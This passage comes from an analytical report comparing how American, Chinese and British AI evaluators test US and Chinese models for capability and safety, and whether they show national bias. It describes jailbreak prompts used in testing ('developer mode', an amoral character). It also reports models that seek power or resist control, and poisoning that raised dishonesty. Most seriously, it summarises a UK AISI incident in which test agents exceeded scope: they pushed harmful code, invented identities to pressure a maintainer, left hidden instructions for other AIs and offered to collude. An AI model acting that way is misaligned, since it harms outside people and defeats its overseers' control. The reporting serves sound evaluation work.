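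Estimates from outside government also show a longer lag on private tests, and CAISI's estimate of eight months matches the low end of their range. The outside data have weaknesses, though. Some of the private benchmarks are only partly private. Testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a host can degrade a model slightly without anyone noticing. OpenAI had access to part of the private benchmark FrontierMath, which may have raised its models' scores. All three weaknesses would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 itself.

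A reader's comment under the same analysis compares CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 results with the official ones. CAISI scored Opus 4.6 at 63 percent and GPT-5.5 at 79 percent, while their official scores were about 69 and 85. CAISI averages the tasks differently, which may explain the gap, but its method didn't inflate the American models' scores on this test. V4 had no official score, so the comparison can't show whether CAISI marked V4 down by more.

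### Whether the hard tests single out Chinese models

CAISI's table allows a rough check. If the hard tests expose a specifically Chinese weakness, or if CAISI's versions of them favour American models, the gap between an American and a Chinese model should widen more on those tests than the gap between two American ones. The figures below are average leads in percentage points:

| | Six public tests | Three hard tests | Change |
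|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6's lead over V4 | −0.7 | 15.7 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.6 | 4.7 | 19.7 | +15.0 |

Opus 4.6 does slightly worse than V4 on the public tests and much better on the hard ones. The simplest explanation is that hard tests separate models better, because when every model scores above 90 percent, a better one can't score much higher. GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.6 grows by nearly as much on the hard tests, and both of those models are American, so the change need not reflect national bias.

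The GLM-5.2 report gives a similar result, with ExploitBench in place of ARC-AGI-2. Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2 is 12.5 points larger on the hard tests, and GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.8 is 13.5 points larger.

GPT-5.4 mini provides another comparison, because it is an American model with about the same overall ability as V4. V4 leads it by 3.0 points on the six public tests and by 1.5 points on the two hard tests, out of three, for which GPT-5.4 mini has scores. If all American models had a hidden advantage on CAISI's own tests, GPT-5.4 mini should have scored higher than V4 there, but it did not.

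The check is far from conclusive. It rests on three hard tests, and CAISI estimated V4's score on one of them with the same IRT model, which may have pulled the score towards what V4's other results predicted.

Percentage points are also a misleading measure near the top of the scale, because a rise from 94 to 99 percent counts the same as a rise from 50 to 55, although it removes five sixths of the errors. Using odds instead avoids this but makes the answer depend on the mathematics contests. Without them, Opus 4.6's advantage over V4 is 1.7 times as large on the hard tests as on the public ones, and GPT-5.5's advantage over Opus 4.6 is 1.6 times as large, so the two gaps still widen about equally. OTIS-AIME has to be left out because GPT-5.5's perfect score gives it infinite odds, but including PUMaC and SMT changes the figures to 2.1 and 1.2, which would suggest that V4 does lose more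 than an American model. Most of that difference comes from GPT-5.5's 99 percent on SMT, where one more wrong answer would greatly change the odds. Ordinary difficulty seems the more likely explanation, but a moderate Chinese disadvantage on held-out tests would also fit the data.

### Precautions, and results that favoured Chinese models

CAISI took steps to avoid accidentally underrating the Chinese models. It ran V4 and GLM-5.2 with their developers' recommended settings, including the maximum amount of reasoning. It also reproduced the developers' published scores on GPQA for both models and on a mathematics contest for GLM-5.2. A faulty installation would probably have kept the scores from matching.

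CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt that Z.ai had written. The prompt asks only for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence, but without it the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. That is more than the difference between GLM-5.2 and the best American models on any of the three contests. An evaluator who didn't use the prompt could have reported a clear American lead in mathematics without intending any bias.

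Every model had the same simple agent program and the same token budget on the cyber and software tasks. This treats the models alike in one sense, but developers tune their models for different programs, and there may be no program that suits every model equally. A budget in dollars might also have let V4 work for longer than the token budget did, because V4's tokens are cheap and Nous Research had found that open models tend to use more tokens for the same work. CAISI doesn't report how often V4 ran out of budget, so the token limit may have had no effect.

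For the capability tests in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their external safety filters switched off. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 without filters, so this made the comparison more equal. But this access also shows how much closer CAISI is to American developers than to Chinese ones. It could test Mythos Preview, which Anthropic hadn't released to the public, but it has no comparable access to models that Chinese companies hold back. If China's best unreleased models are well ahead of its published ones, CAISI's estimates will overstate the national gap.

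Several findings favoured the Chinese models. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most of the benchmarks compared, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because no other American model was comparable to V4 in both performance and price per token. This comparison is fairer than one with an expensive flagship.

GLM-5.2 did much better on security than R1-0528 had the year before. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks, selected the most effective for each model and situation, and never hijacked GLM-5.2 with them. When an automated system developed new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks.

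CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to help with ten tasks that involved developing working exploits, and that it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did with their filters on, as they are for ordinary customers. CAISI's mixed results are hard to explain if it simply wants Chinese models to look bad. The finding that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks is weaker evidence of fairness, because the House committee chairmen cited GLM-5.2's strength as a danger.

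### Estimates from outside government

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI probably had a political agenda. It noted that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows it holding steady. On that index, V4 was level with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, which was released 2.2 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a website that tracks the scores.

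Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Its measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, also combines many benchmarks. Four months is half of CAISI's figure, but the two estimates disagree less than that suggests.

Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is clearly better, after allowing for uncertainty in both scores. The lag would be six months if it required the open-weight model to score higher. The average gap was 8 points on the index, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI also calculates that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so a gap of 8 points equals about seven months. Epoch AI's gap is nearly as long as CAISI's when it is measured from a trend line, as CAISI measures its own.

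The same scores can yield different lags because frontier models are released at intervals. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to estimate the lag: compare the trailing model with the frontier model that scores just below it, compare it with the one that scores just above it, or fit trend lines. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from that November, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 is therefore eight months behind if counted from GPT-5 and five if counted from Gemini 3 Pro. The first figure overstates the lag, because Kimi K2.6 is better than GPT-5, and the second understates it.

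The lags based on Artificial Analysis scores are measured from the first closed model to equal or beat the open-weight one, so they tend to be short. This can't explain the whole difference between 2.2 months and eight. The index must also rate V4 higher than CAISI's benchmarks do.

Other estimates cover the second half of 2026. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and a longtime advocate of open-source software, estimated a lag of 4.4 months using data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a version of the Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

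| Subject | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | 2.2 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, spring 2026, private tests | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Best open-weight models, spring 2026, public tests | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models* |
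| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 | CAISI, from its match with GPT-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| Best open-weight models, September 2026 | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2.1 | Raschka |

CAISI's figures are within the range of estimates, toward the long end. Its estimate for V4 is close to the average lag Epoch AI has found for Chinese models since 2023, which is seven months, with a range of four to 14. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag had grown since January 2025 on both private and public tests, so The Decoder's complaint about the widening gap is only partly right.

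CAISI estimated a shorter lag in cyber than a later independent analysis did. In June, CAISI put GLM-5.2 a little over four months behind. In October, Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The dates and tests differ, so this is weak evidence that CAISI exaggerated the Chinese model's hacking ability. Artificial Analysis disagrees with both estimates. In October, it ranked a DeepSeek model second in the world on its cyber evaluation, according to Park (2026) in South Korea's Electronic Times.

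All these figures go out of date quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 to 93 days by 3 December because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. CAISI's eight-month estimate describes a model that several Chinese releases had overtaken by the end of 2026.

Most of the estimates also compare open-weight models with closed ones, and the best closed models are American. Part of the apparent national gap may therefore come from the difference between companies that publish their weights and companies that don't. Among open-weight models alone, Chinese models lead. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

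## Chinese state-affiliated evaluations of American and Chinese models

Like CAISI in the United States, Beijing-AISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory in China have tested models from both countries. In the broadest of the Chinese tests, models from the American company Anthropic ranked safest, which is not the result we would expect if Chinese testers simply favoured Chinese models.

| Tester | Tie to the state | American models tested | Are models named? |
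|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-AISI | City backing and grants | 12 of 22 | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | City backing | 9 of 18 in 2025, 5 of 13 in 2026 | Yes, in 2026 |
| CAICT | Institute under the industry ministry | None in its July 2025 results | Rarely |
| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | Led by the industry ministry | Test still being built | Test still being built |

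City-backed institutes test American models and publish their scores by name, while CAICT, which belongs to a ministry, tests Chinese models and withholds most of their names. There are too few institutions to call this a pattern, but it means that nearly all the Chinese evidence about home bias comes from the testers least closely tied to the central government.

Chinese testers and the companies they test know each other, much as CAISI knows the American developers. Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), whose contributors included staff from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the model developer MiniMax, along with researchers from Cambridge and other foreign institutions. The report calls for countries to coordinate safety evaluations so that the results are comparable and open to review.

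### How ForesightSafety Bench works

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Beijing-AISI's test of 12 American and 10 Chinese models. The test covers 20 broad areas of risk, called pillars, divided into 94 narrower dimensions. Six pillars concern harmful content, such as hate speech and privacy violations, and eight concern industries, such as finance and healthcare. The other six cover AI agents, robots, science, social behaviour, the environment and catastrophic risks.

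A model's score is the percentage of its responses that count as unsafe, so lower is better. In most tests, GPT-4o, an American model, graded the responses using written instructions for each kind of risk. Some behaviour is hard to spot in a single answer, so the researchers compared answers given under different conditions. To test for flattery, for example, they asked a factual question twice, the second time adding that the user believed a wrong answer.

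Using an American model, GPT-4o, as the grader leaves less room for a Chinese evaluator to favour Chinese models, although Beijing-AISI still wrote the instructions. GPT-4o was also one of the 22 models tested, so it graded its own answers. It doesn't seem to have generally graded them leniently, since it marked 61 percent of its answers on catastrophic risks as unsafe, which put it 17th.

On the content, industry, science and environment pillars, the researchers also tried five jailbreaks from Jailbreak Chat, a public collection. One tells the model to play an amoral character invented by Machiavelli, and another asks it to pretend it has a "developer mode" without rules. These attacks are old; several address the model as ChatGPT, and two refer to a 2021 knowledge cutoff.

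Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 25 percent of the science questions when asked directly, but to fewer than 2 percent when the same kind of question came with a jailbreak. The jailbreak itself probably triggered the refusals, perhaps because developers have had years to train models to recognise familiar ones. The low rate under attack is therefore weak evidence that the model would resist a new jailbreak.

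### Claude's lead and DeepSeek's uncertain place

Tong and colleagues rank 18 of the models overall, placing the Claude models first and the DeepSeek and GPT models alongside or close behind. They describe Gemini and Llama as less stable under attack. The detailed results support Claude's first place much better than they support DeepSeek's position.

These are the percentages of unsafe responses when the researchers used jailbreaks:

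| Model | Content | Industry | Environment | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 | no score |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.7 | 2.5 | 11.1 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.5 | 3.6 | 10.0 | no score |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.6 | 13.4 | 10.4 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.1 | 24.8 | 27.3 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale | 45.3 | 39.0 | 58.8 | 55.3 |

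DeepSeek V3.2 came 13th of 18 on both content and industry, and Speciale, a version built for long reasoning, came last on all four. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the Chinese model that followed Claude most closely.

The paper's published average violation rates seem to leave out the jailbreak results. A plain average of the 20 pillars, using the scores without jailbreaks, is 23.3 percent for Speciale, which matches the published figure. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B it is 10.4 percent, and the published figure is 10.5. The ranking may also leave out the jailbreak results, but the paper gives no formula for turning the 20 pillars into one rank.

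Leaving them out helps DeepSeek V3.2, which tied for fourth on both content and industry when asked directly. Those two groups make up 14 of the 20 pillars, so a ranking based on places could put it near the top. A ranking by average percentage would still put it in the middle, at about 12 percent, compared with 7.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9.5 for Gemini 3 Flash.

The GPT models' position is harder to explain. The results for those 14 pillars include no GPT or Grok models, so a reader can't check how GPT came to rank beside DeepSeek.

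The written summary also describes DeepSeek more favorably than Google. It calls Gemini unstable, which fits Gemini 2.5 Flash's collapse under attack, but both newer Gemini models resisted better than DeepSeek V3.2 on content and industry. The summary thus judges Gemini by its weakest model while placing DeepSeek near the top based on the stronger of its two. This is the paper's clearest sign of possible home bias, and it is in the description rather than the measurements. The researchers do not conceal the evidence, since they print the scores that contradict their summary and repeatedly single out Speciale as unsafe.

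### Where Chinese models did well and badly

The published scores can also be averaged by country. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses, with the number of models in brackets.

| Area | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 46.6 (12) | 56.7 (10) |
| Social behaviour | 49.6 (12) | 59.5 (10) |
| Catastrophic risks | 38.0 (12) | 51.8 (10) |
| Environment, with jailbreaks | 9.9 (12) | 15.4 (10) |
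| Content, with jailbreaks | 9.4 (8) | 10.9 (10) |
| Industry, with jailbreaks | 10.9 (8) | 11.0 (10) |
| Science, with jailbreaks | 26.7 (5) | 22.0 (8) |

Chinese models did worse than American models in all four areas where Beijing-AISI published scores for every model. They came closest to the American models, or beat them, in the areas where some American scores are missing. The GPT and Grok models gave almost no unsafe answers to the jailbreaks about the environment. If they did equally well on content and industry, the average American rates of unsafe answers there would fall to about 7 and 8 percent. But removing Speciale alone would lower the Chinese averages to about the same level, so these two comparisons don't show a reliable lead for either country.

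The developer matters more than the country, since without Claude and GPT the American average for social behaviour would be 58.4 percent, almost the same as the Chinese average. Claude isn't uniformly safe. In the robot tests, which check whether a model will plan a dangerous action such as pouring boiling water on a cat, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the worst score of all 22 models, at 69 percent. GPT-5.2 had the best, at 9 percent, and the best Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-4.7, scored 37 percent.

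Some Chinese models did unusually well on particular risks. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the lowest score of any model for helping with weapons of mass destruction, at 5.6 percent. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 were the only models that never sought power or resisted control in scenarios designed to tempt them to. Both of ByteDance's Doubao models failed 93 percent of those scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed slightly more.

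Chinese models did worst on psychological manipulation. The researchers told each model to act as a cruel psychologist and counted it as safe if it refused. Eight of the ten Chinese models and seven of the twelve American ones complied every time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

Tests like this partly measure how well a model follows instructions. The paper describes models as deceiving "spontaneously", but the grading instructions for bluffing refer to a bluff the model was asked to perform. A model that bluffed badly would have counted as safe. This makes the social scores less informative for every model, and might penalise those that follow instructions most faithfully.

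Two apparent mistakes are more worrying. One test, on which lower scores are better, checks whether an agent stops when a person tells it to. Every other model's score is a whole number between 2 and 100, but Qwen3-Max has 0.11 and Kimi K2.5 has 0.09. These are almost certainly 11 and 9 percent, entered as fractions. If the ranking used the printed figures, Kimi K2.5 came first on this test instead of fifth, and Qwen3-Max came second instead of joint sixth. Such an error would favour Chinese models even if nobody intended it.

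The other problem is with the results on GPQA, a set of four-choice science questions that CAISI also uses. Random guessing would be wrong 75 percent of the time. Fourteen of the 21 models with scores have violation rates between 74 and 79 percent, and GPT-4o's is 98 percent. Yet CAISI found that DeepSeek V3.1, an earlier version of a model in this test, answered 79 percent correctly. Either the scoring failed or the violation rates don't measure wrong answers. GPQA is only a fifth of one pillar, so it can't have changed the overall ranking much.

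The choice of topics could favour Chinese models even if every score were right. None of the 20 pillars measures political censorship, a subject on which CAISI had found Chinese models weak. Historical or political distortion is included as one kind of misinformation, but whoever writes the test decides what counts as distortion. Beijing-AISI would also find it awkward to publish a test that penalised models for obeying Chinese law.

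Publishing a ranking with an American model in first place is still evidence against simple favouritism, as is reporting higher violation rates for Chinese models. But as with the Italian skating judge, putting a foreign competitor first doesn't rule out bias. Beijing-AISI has made its questions public, so outsiders can rerun the tests to catch grading errors, though this wouldn't reveal a slanted choice of questions.

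### Shanghai's risk zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) sorts risks into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for ordinary release with monitoring, one in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and controlled release, and one in the red zone should have its development or release suspended. The laboratory tested nine American models, eight Chinese and one French.

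| Risk | Finding in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber attack | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical | Possibly yellow for most |

No model was in the red zone for any of these risks. The summary describes the zones by type of model rather than by name, so it shows no split between countries. The test included reasoning models from both countries, such as DeepSeek's R1-0528 and OpenAI's o4-mini. For cyber attack and uncontrolled research, every American and Chinese model was in the same zone.

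Broad zones like these make favouritism harder to detect, because two models can differ considerably and still both be green. But the laboratory also published detailed scores for general ability, and these don't favour Chinese models. On GAIA, a test of agents that use tools, o4-mini scored 61 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60, while R1-0528 scored 50. On GPQA, R1-0528 scored 69.7 percent in Shanghai AI Lab's evaluation, more than 11 points below the score that CAISI later gave it. Different settings could explain the gap, but national bias on either side would have pushed the scores in the opposite direction.

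The latest version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) appears to be 1.5, dated 15 February 2026. It covers eight Chinese and five American models, and no longer includes DeepSeek's. Neither version includes the laboratory's own Intern models, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves outsiders without a comparison between Intern and its rivals.

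Version 1.5 gives scores by name for cyber attack and persuasion, but doesn't assign the models to zones there. Higher scores mean greater risk:

| Model | Cyber attack (0 to 1) | Shift in another model's opinion | Success at manipulating votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.335 | 4.87 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.280 | 2.69 | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.190 | 3.25 | 87.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 0.170 | 3.64 | 94.4% |
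| GLM-4.7 | 0.166 | 3.97 | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.161 | 5.21 | 92.7% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 0.153 | 3.37 | 68.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.075 | 4.37 | 91.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.063 | 3.96 | 71.4% |
| Grok 4 | 0.012 | 3.62 | 79.2% |

The cyber score comes from 32 simulated attacks, with five attempts at each. Seventeen involve one machine with a known flaw and count for 20 percent of the score. Seven involve several machines, usually including some without flaws, and count for 30 percent. Five require breaking into one machine to reach the next, also for 30 percent, and three involve getting past a firewall, for 20 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at 59, 37, 13.3 and 33.3 percent of these respectively, so its score is:

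0.2 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.2 × 0.333 ≈ 0.335

The report says that no model got past any of the firewalls, but its results show Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax getting past one each. Removing those successes would lower those three models' scores but leave the ranking unchanged.

Claude's first place means less here than in Beijing's test, because readers can take a high cyber score as praise or as a warning. The same is true of CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was strong at hacking.

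The persuasion results are more useful, because persuading people against their interests is clearly a risk. They show no national pattern. In these tests, a model tried to change the opinion or vote of another AI model. GPT-5.2 had the smallest average effect on opinions and the lowest success with votes. Doubao, a Chinese model, manipulated votes most successfully, and Gemini 3 Pro had the largest effect on opinions. An evaluator trying to make American models look dangerous would probably not have reported GPT-5.2 as the safest on both measures.

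Liu and colleagues also publish unfavourable findings about named Chinese models. They trained four open-weight models, three of them Chinese, on good examples mixed with incorrect medical advice. Even when only 1 percent of the examples were bad, the dishonesty rate rose by about 30 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and about 24 for ByteDance's Seed-OSS. This is evidence against the idea that the laboratory suppresses bad news about Chinese companies, although outsiders cannot know what it chose not to publish.

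### Testing at home and keeping names back

CAICT's benchmark can't show whether it favours Chinese models over American ones, because its reported results cover Chinese models. CAICT runs the benchmark with an industry alliance that helps bring in companies. According to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, CAICT published new results every quarter but did not reveal which company received each score. In late 2024 it tested seven language models and nine models that handle images as well as text.

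The same issue described the benchmark as narrowing to hallucination. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* later withdrew that conclusion, which had overlooked a set of detailed tests of models that write code. In July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Most of the individual results are anonymous, including those of the two high-risk models.

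CAICT doesn't name the companies whose models it tests, whereas figure skating kept its judges anonymous. This may encourage companies to take part, since a bad result won't drive away customers. It also keeps buyers from avoiding the two high-risk models, and outsiders from checking whether CAICT is harder on some companies than on others.

CAICT discloses some problems with Chinese models. After a joint test with the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, it reported that 6 percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. Its report also describes a Chinese reasoning model from 2025 whose rate of harmful output rose by 200 percent under attack, but doesn't name the model.

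For the 2026 round, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The tests fall into five categories:

- the models themselves, including those that write code
- the platforms on which companies develop models
- applications, such as AI smartphones
- the use of AI agents to automate security work
- infrastructure, including how much coding AI does on its own

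Companies volunteer for CAICT's certificates, whereas CAISI can download a model and test it without asking the developer. CAICT may therefore be under pressure to keep its participants happy, much as credit rating agencies are when borrowers pay them. That pressure would make it lenient towards Chinese models in general, but measuring the leniency would require running foreign models through the same tests.

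A second test from the industry ministry may have the same limitation. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reported in July that the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre was recruiting companies and experts to help build a benchmark. The benchmark is meant to cover 31 risks, judge models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and combine automated attacks with human oversight.

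The centre wants the benchmark to help industry comply with safety rules, which suggests it is mainly for products sold in China. Inviting companies to help write it brings in expertise but also lets them steer it away from their own weaknesses. If only Chinese developers take part, the benchmark could suit Chinese models better than foreign ones.

### The minister and the American models

Senior officials have been less restrained than the institutes. On 13 September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a signed article in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen said Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a point at which AI greatly improves the discovery of software flaws and the creation of malware. He called this a serious risk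 to China's critical infrastructure but gave no example of an attack.

The concern is reasonable, given that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. But both models he named are American, and attackers can also download capable Chinese models, such as GLM-5.2.

A minister responsible for foreign espionage has an obvious reason to focus on foreign threats, so his choice of examples is weak evidence of how a Chinese laboratory would score the same models. His warning also can't be treated as a finding of the Beijing and Shanghai institutes, because the tests they published in February didn't include Claude Mythos or GPT-5.5-Cyber.

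## Tests by Britain and the European Union, and joint assessments

Testers in Britain and the European Union have less at stake than CAISI or the Chinese institutes in a contest between American and Chinese models, so they could act as the neutral judge in the skating example. But UK AISI sometimes works with CAISI, and the two published a joint test of a Chinese model in July 2026.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

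Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of its hacking ability. Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights, and the institutes explain that they could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted.

They reported results on two. ExploitBench, which CAISI had already used for GLM-5.2, has 41 tasks based on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and gives credit for partial progress towards an attack. "The Last Ones" is UK AISI's simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place:

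| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on an ExploitBench target, which is the most serious outcome. The American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it.

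The institutes don't state which of them ran which test. The British institute probably ran the simulated network, which is British, and CAISI probably ran ExploitBench, which it had used before, but this is a guess. The institutes were clearer in December 2024, when they tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Their report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) had separate sections for the British institute's methods and results on software tasks.

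They don't name the American models behind the averages either, although CAISI had named its comparison models in the GLM-5.2 assessment the same month. Without the names, readers can't calculate how many months Kimi K3 lags behind, check the American scores against anyone else's, or tell whether the public can use the models. The averages also hide how much the American models differ from one another.

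Guessing the models' names from other publications is risky. The joint assessment mentions a model that completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, the same result UK AISI had reported for Mythos Preview. But the assessment describes the models that had completed The Last Ones as publicly released, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

The assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. It has no comparable result for the American models, because the institutes had switched off those models' external safeguards, as CAISI had done in its GLM-5.2 tests.

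### Whether British and American results agree

The American models ranked first in both tests, Kimi K3 second and GLM-5.2 third. Kimi K3 scored 42 percent of the American average on ExploitBench and got 60 percent as far as the American models on the simulated network. The early steps of a network attack may be much easier than the later ones, so the difference between these percentages doesn't show that CAISI's test was harsher.

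Work that the two institutes published separately provides a better check. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July 2026, tested named models on 70 of the institute's own short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, an American model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI had also found the two models' cyber abilities similar, using different tests. If CAISI had marked GLM-5.2 down out of national preference, UK AISI would have had to mark it down by a similar amount for the results to agree.

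The results for DeepSeek V4 are harder to compare because CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag covered mathematics, science and other fields as well as cyber. On the short tasks, UK AISI found V4 comparable to Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an American model that was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it came out. V4's lag on that test must therefore exceed seven months, so UK AISI's summary slightly favours DeepSeek by putting both Chinese models four to seven months behind.

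UK AISI also acknowledges that its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models a little, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this could produce a small bias against Chinese models, even without a national motive. CAISI's tests might have the same problem, so the agreement between the institutes doesn't rule it out.

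Both institutes also set limits in tokens rather than dollars, which may disadvantage a model as cheap as V4. UK AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the network, which cost about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for V4. For $85, V4 could have used about 70 times as many tokens. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, UK AISI found that raising the limit on these networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off, although a model can also get stuck at a step it won't solve however many tokens it is given.

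### The British report on agents that exceeded their task

A few days after the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its tests had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

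In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. Agents also contacted other people, left hidden instructions for other AI systems, and offered to cooperate with agents working on the same task. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

All 19 actions came from American models, 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the models didn't have equal opportunities to misbehave:

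| | Runs | Runs with actions outside the scope | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 stands out, with about one run in five affected. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of one run in 35 doesn't stand out, because if the other five models shared that rate and the runs were independent, 44 runs would include no such action more than a quarter of the time. The runs weren't fully independent, since some agents reused accounts left by earlier ones. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one continuous effort by a single agent.

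UK AISI's public summary doesn't identify the other five models, and the seven may not have included any Chinese ones, so its figures can't establish whether American models behave worse than Chinese ones. Khanna's August letter to the Commerce Department cites a report that Kimi K3 behaved similarly, leaving another organisation's test environment and reaching the open internet.

The test conditions also matter, because UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. UK AISI adds that the prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went outside the scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

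### What officials and state media did with the results

American officials drew opposite conclusions from Kimi K3. The day after its release, White House technology adviser David Sacks warned that the United States could lose the AI race. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that he cited the model's first place on a leaderboard for website code to argue for light regulation. After the joint assessment came out, Lutnick attributed the assessment to CAISI and presented it as evidence that America still led.

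Lutnick's claim was fair for the skills tested, but the institutes had measured only hacking and had called their work preliminary. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026) noted the Commerce Department's position and argued that China was closing the gap quickly. The joint assessment supports both claims, since Kimi K3 trailed the American models but clearly beat GLM-5.2, which was only a month older.

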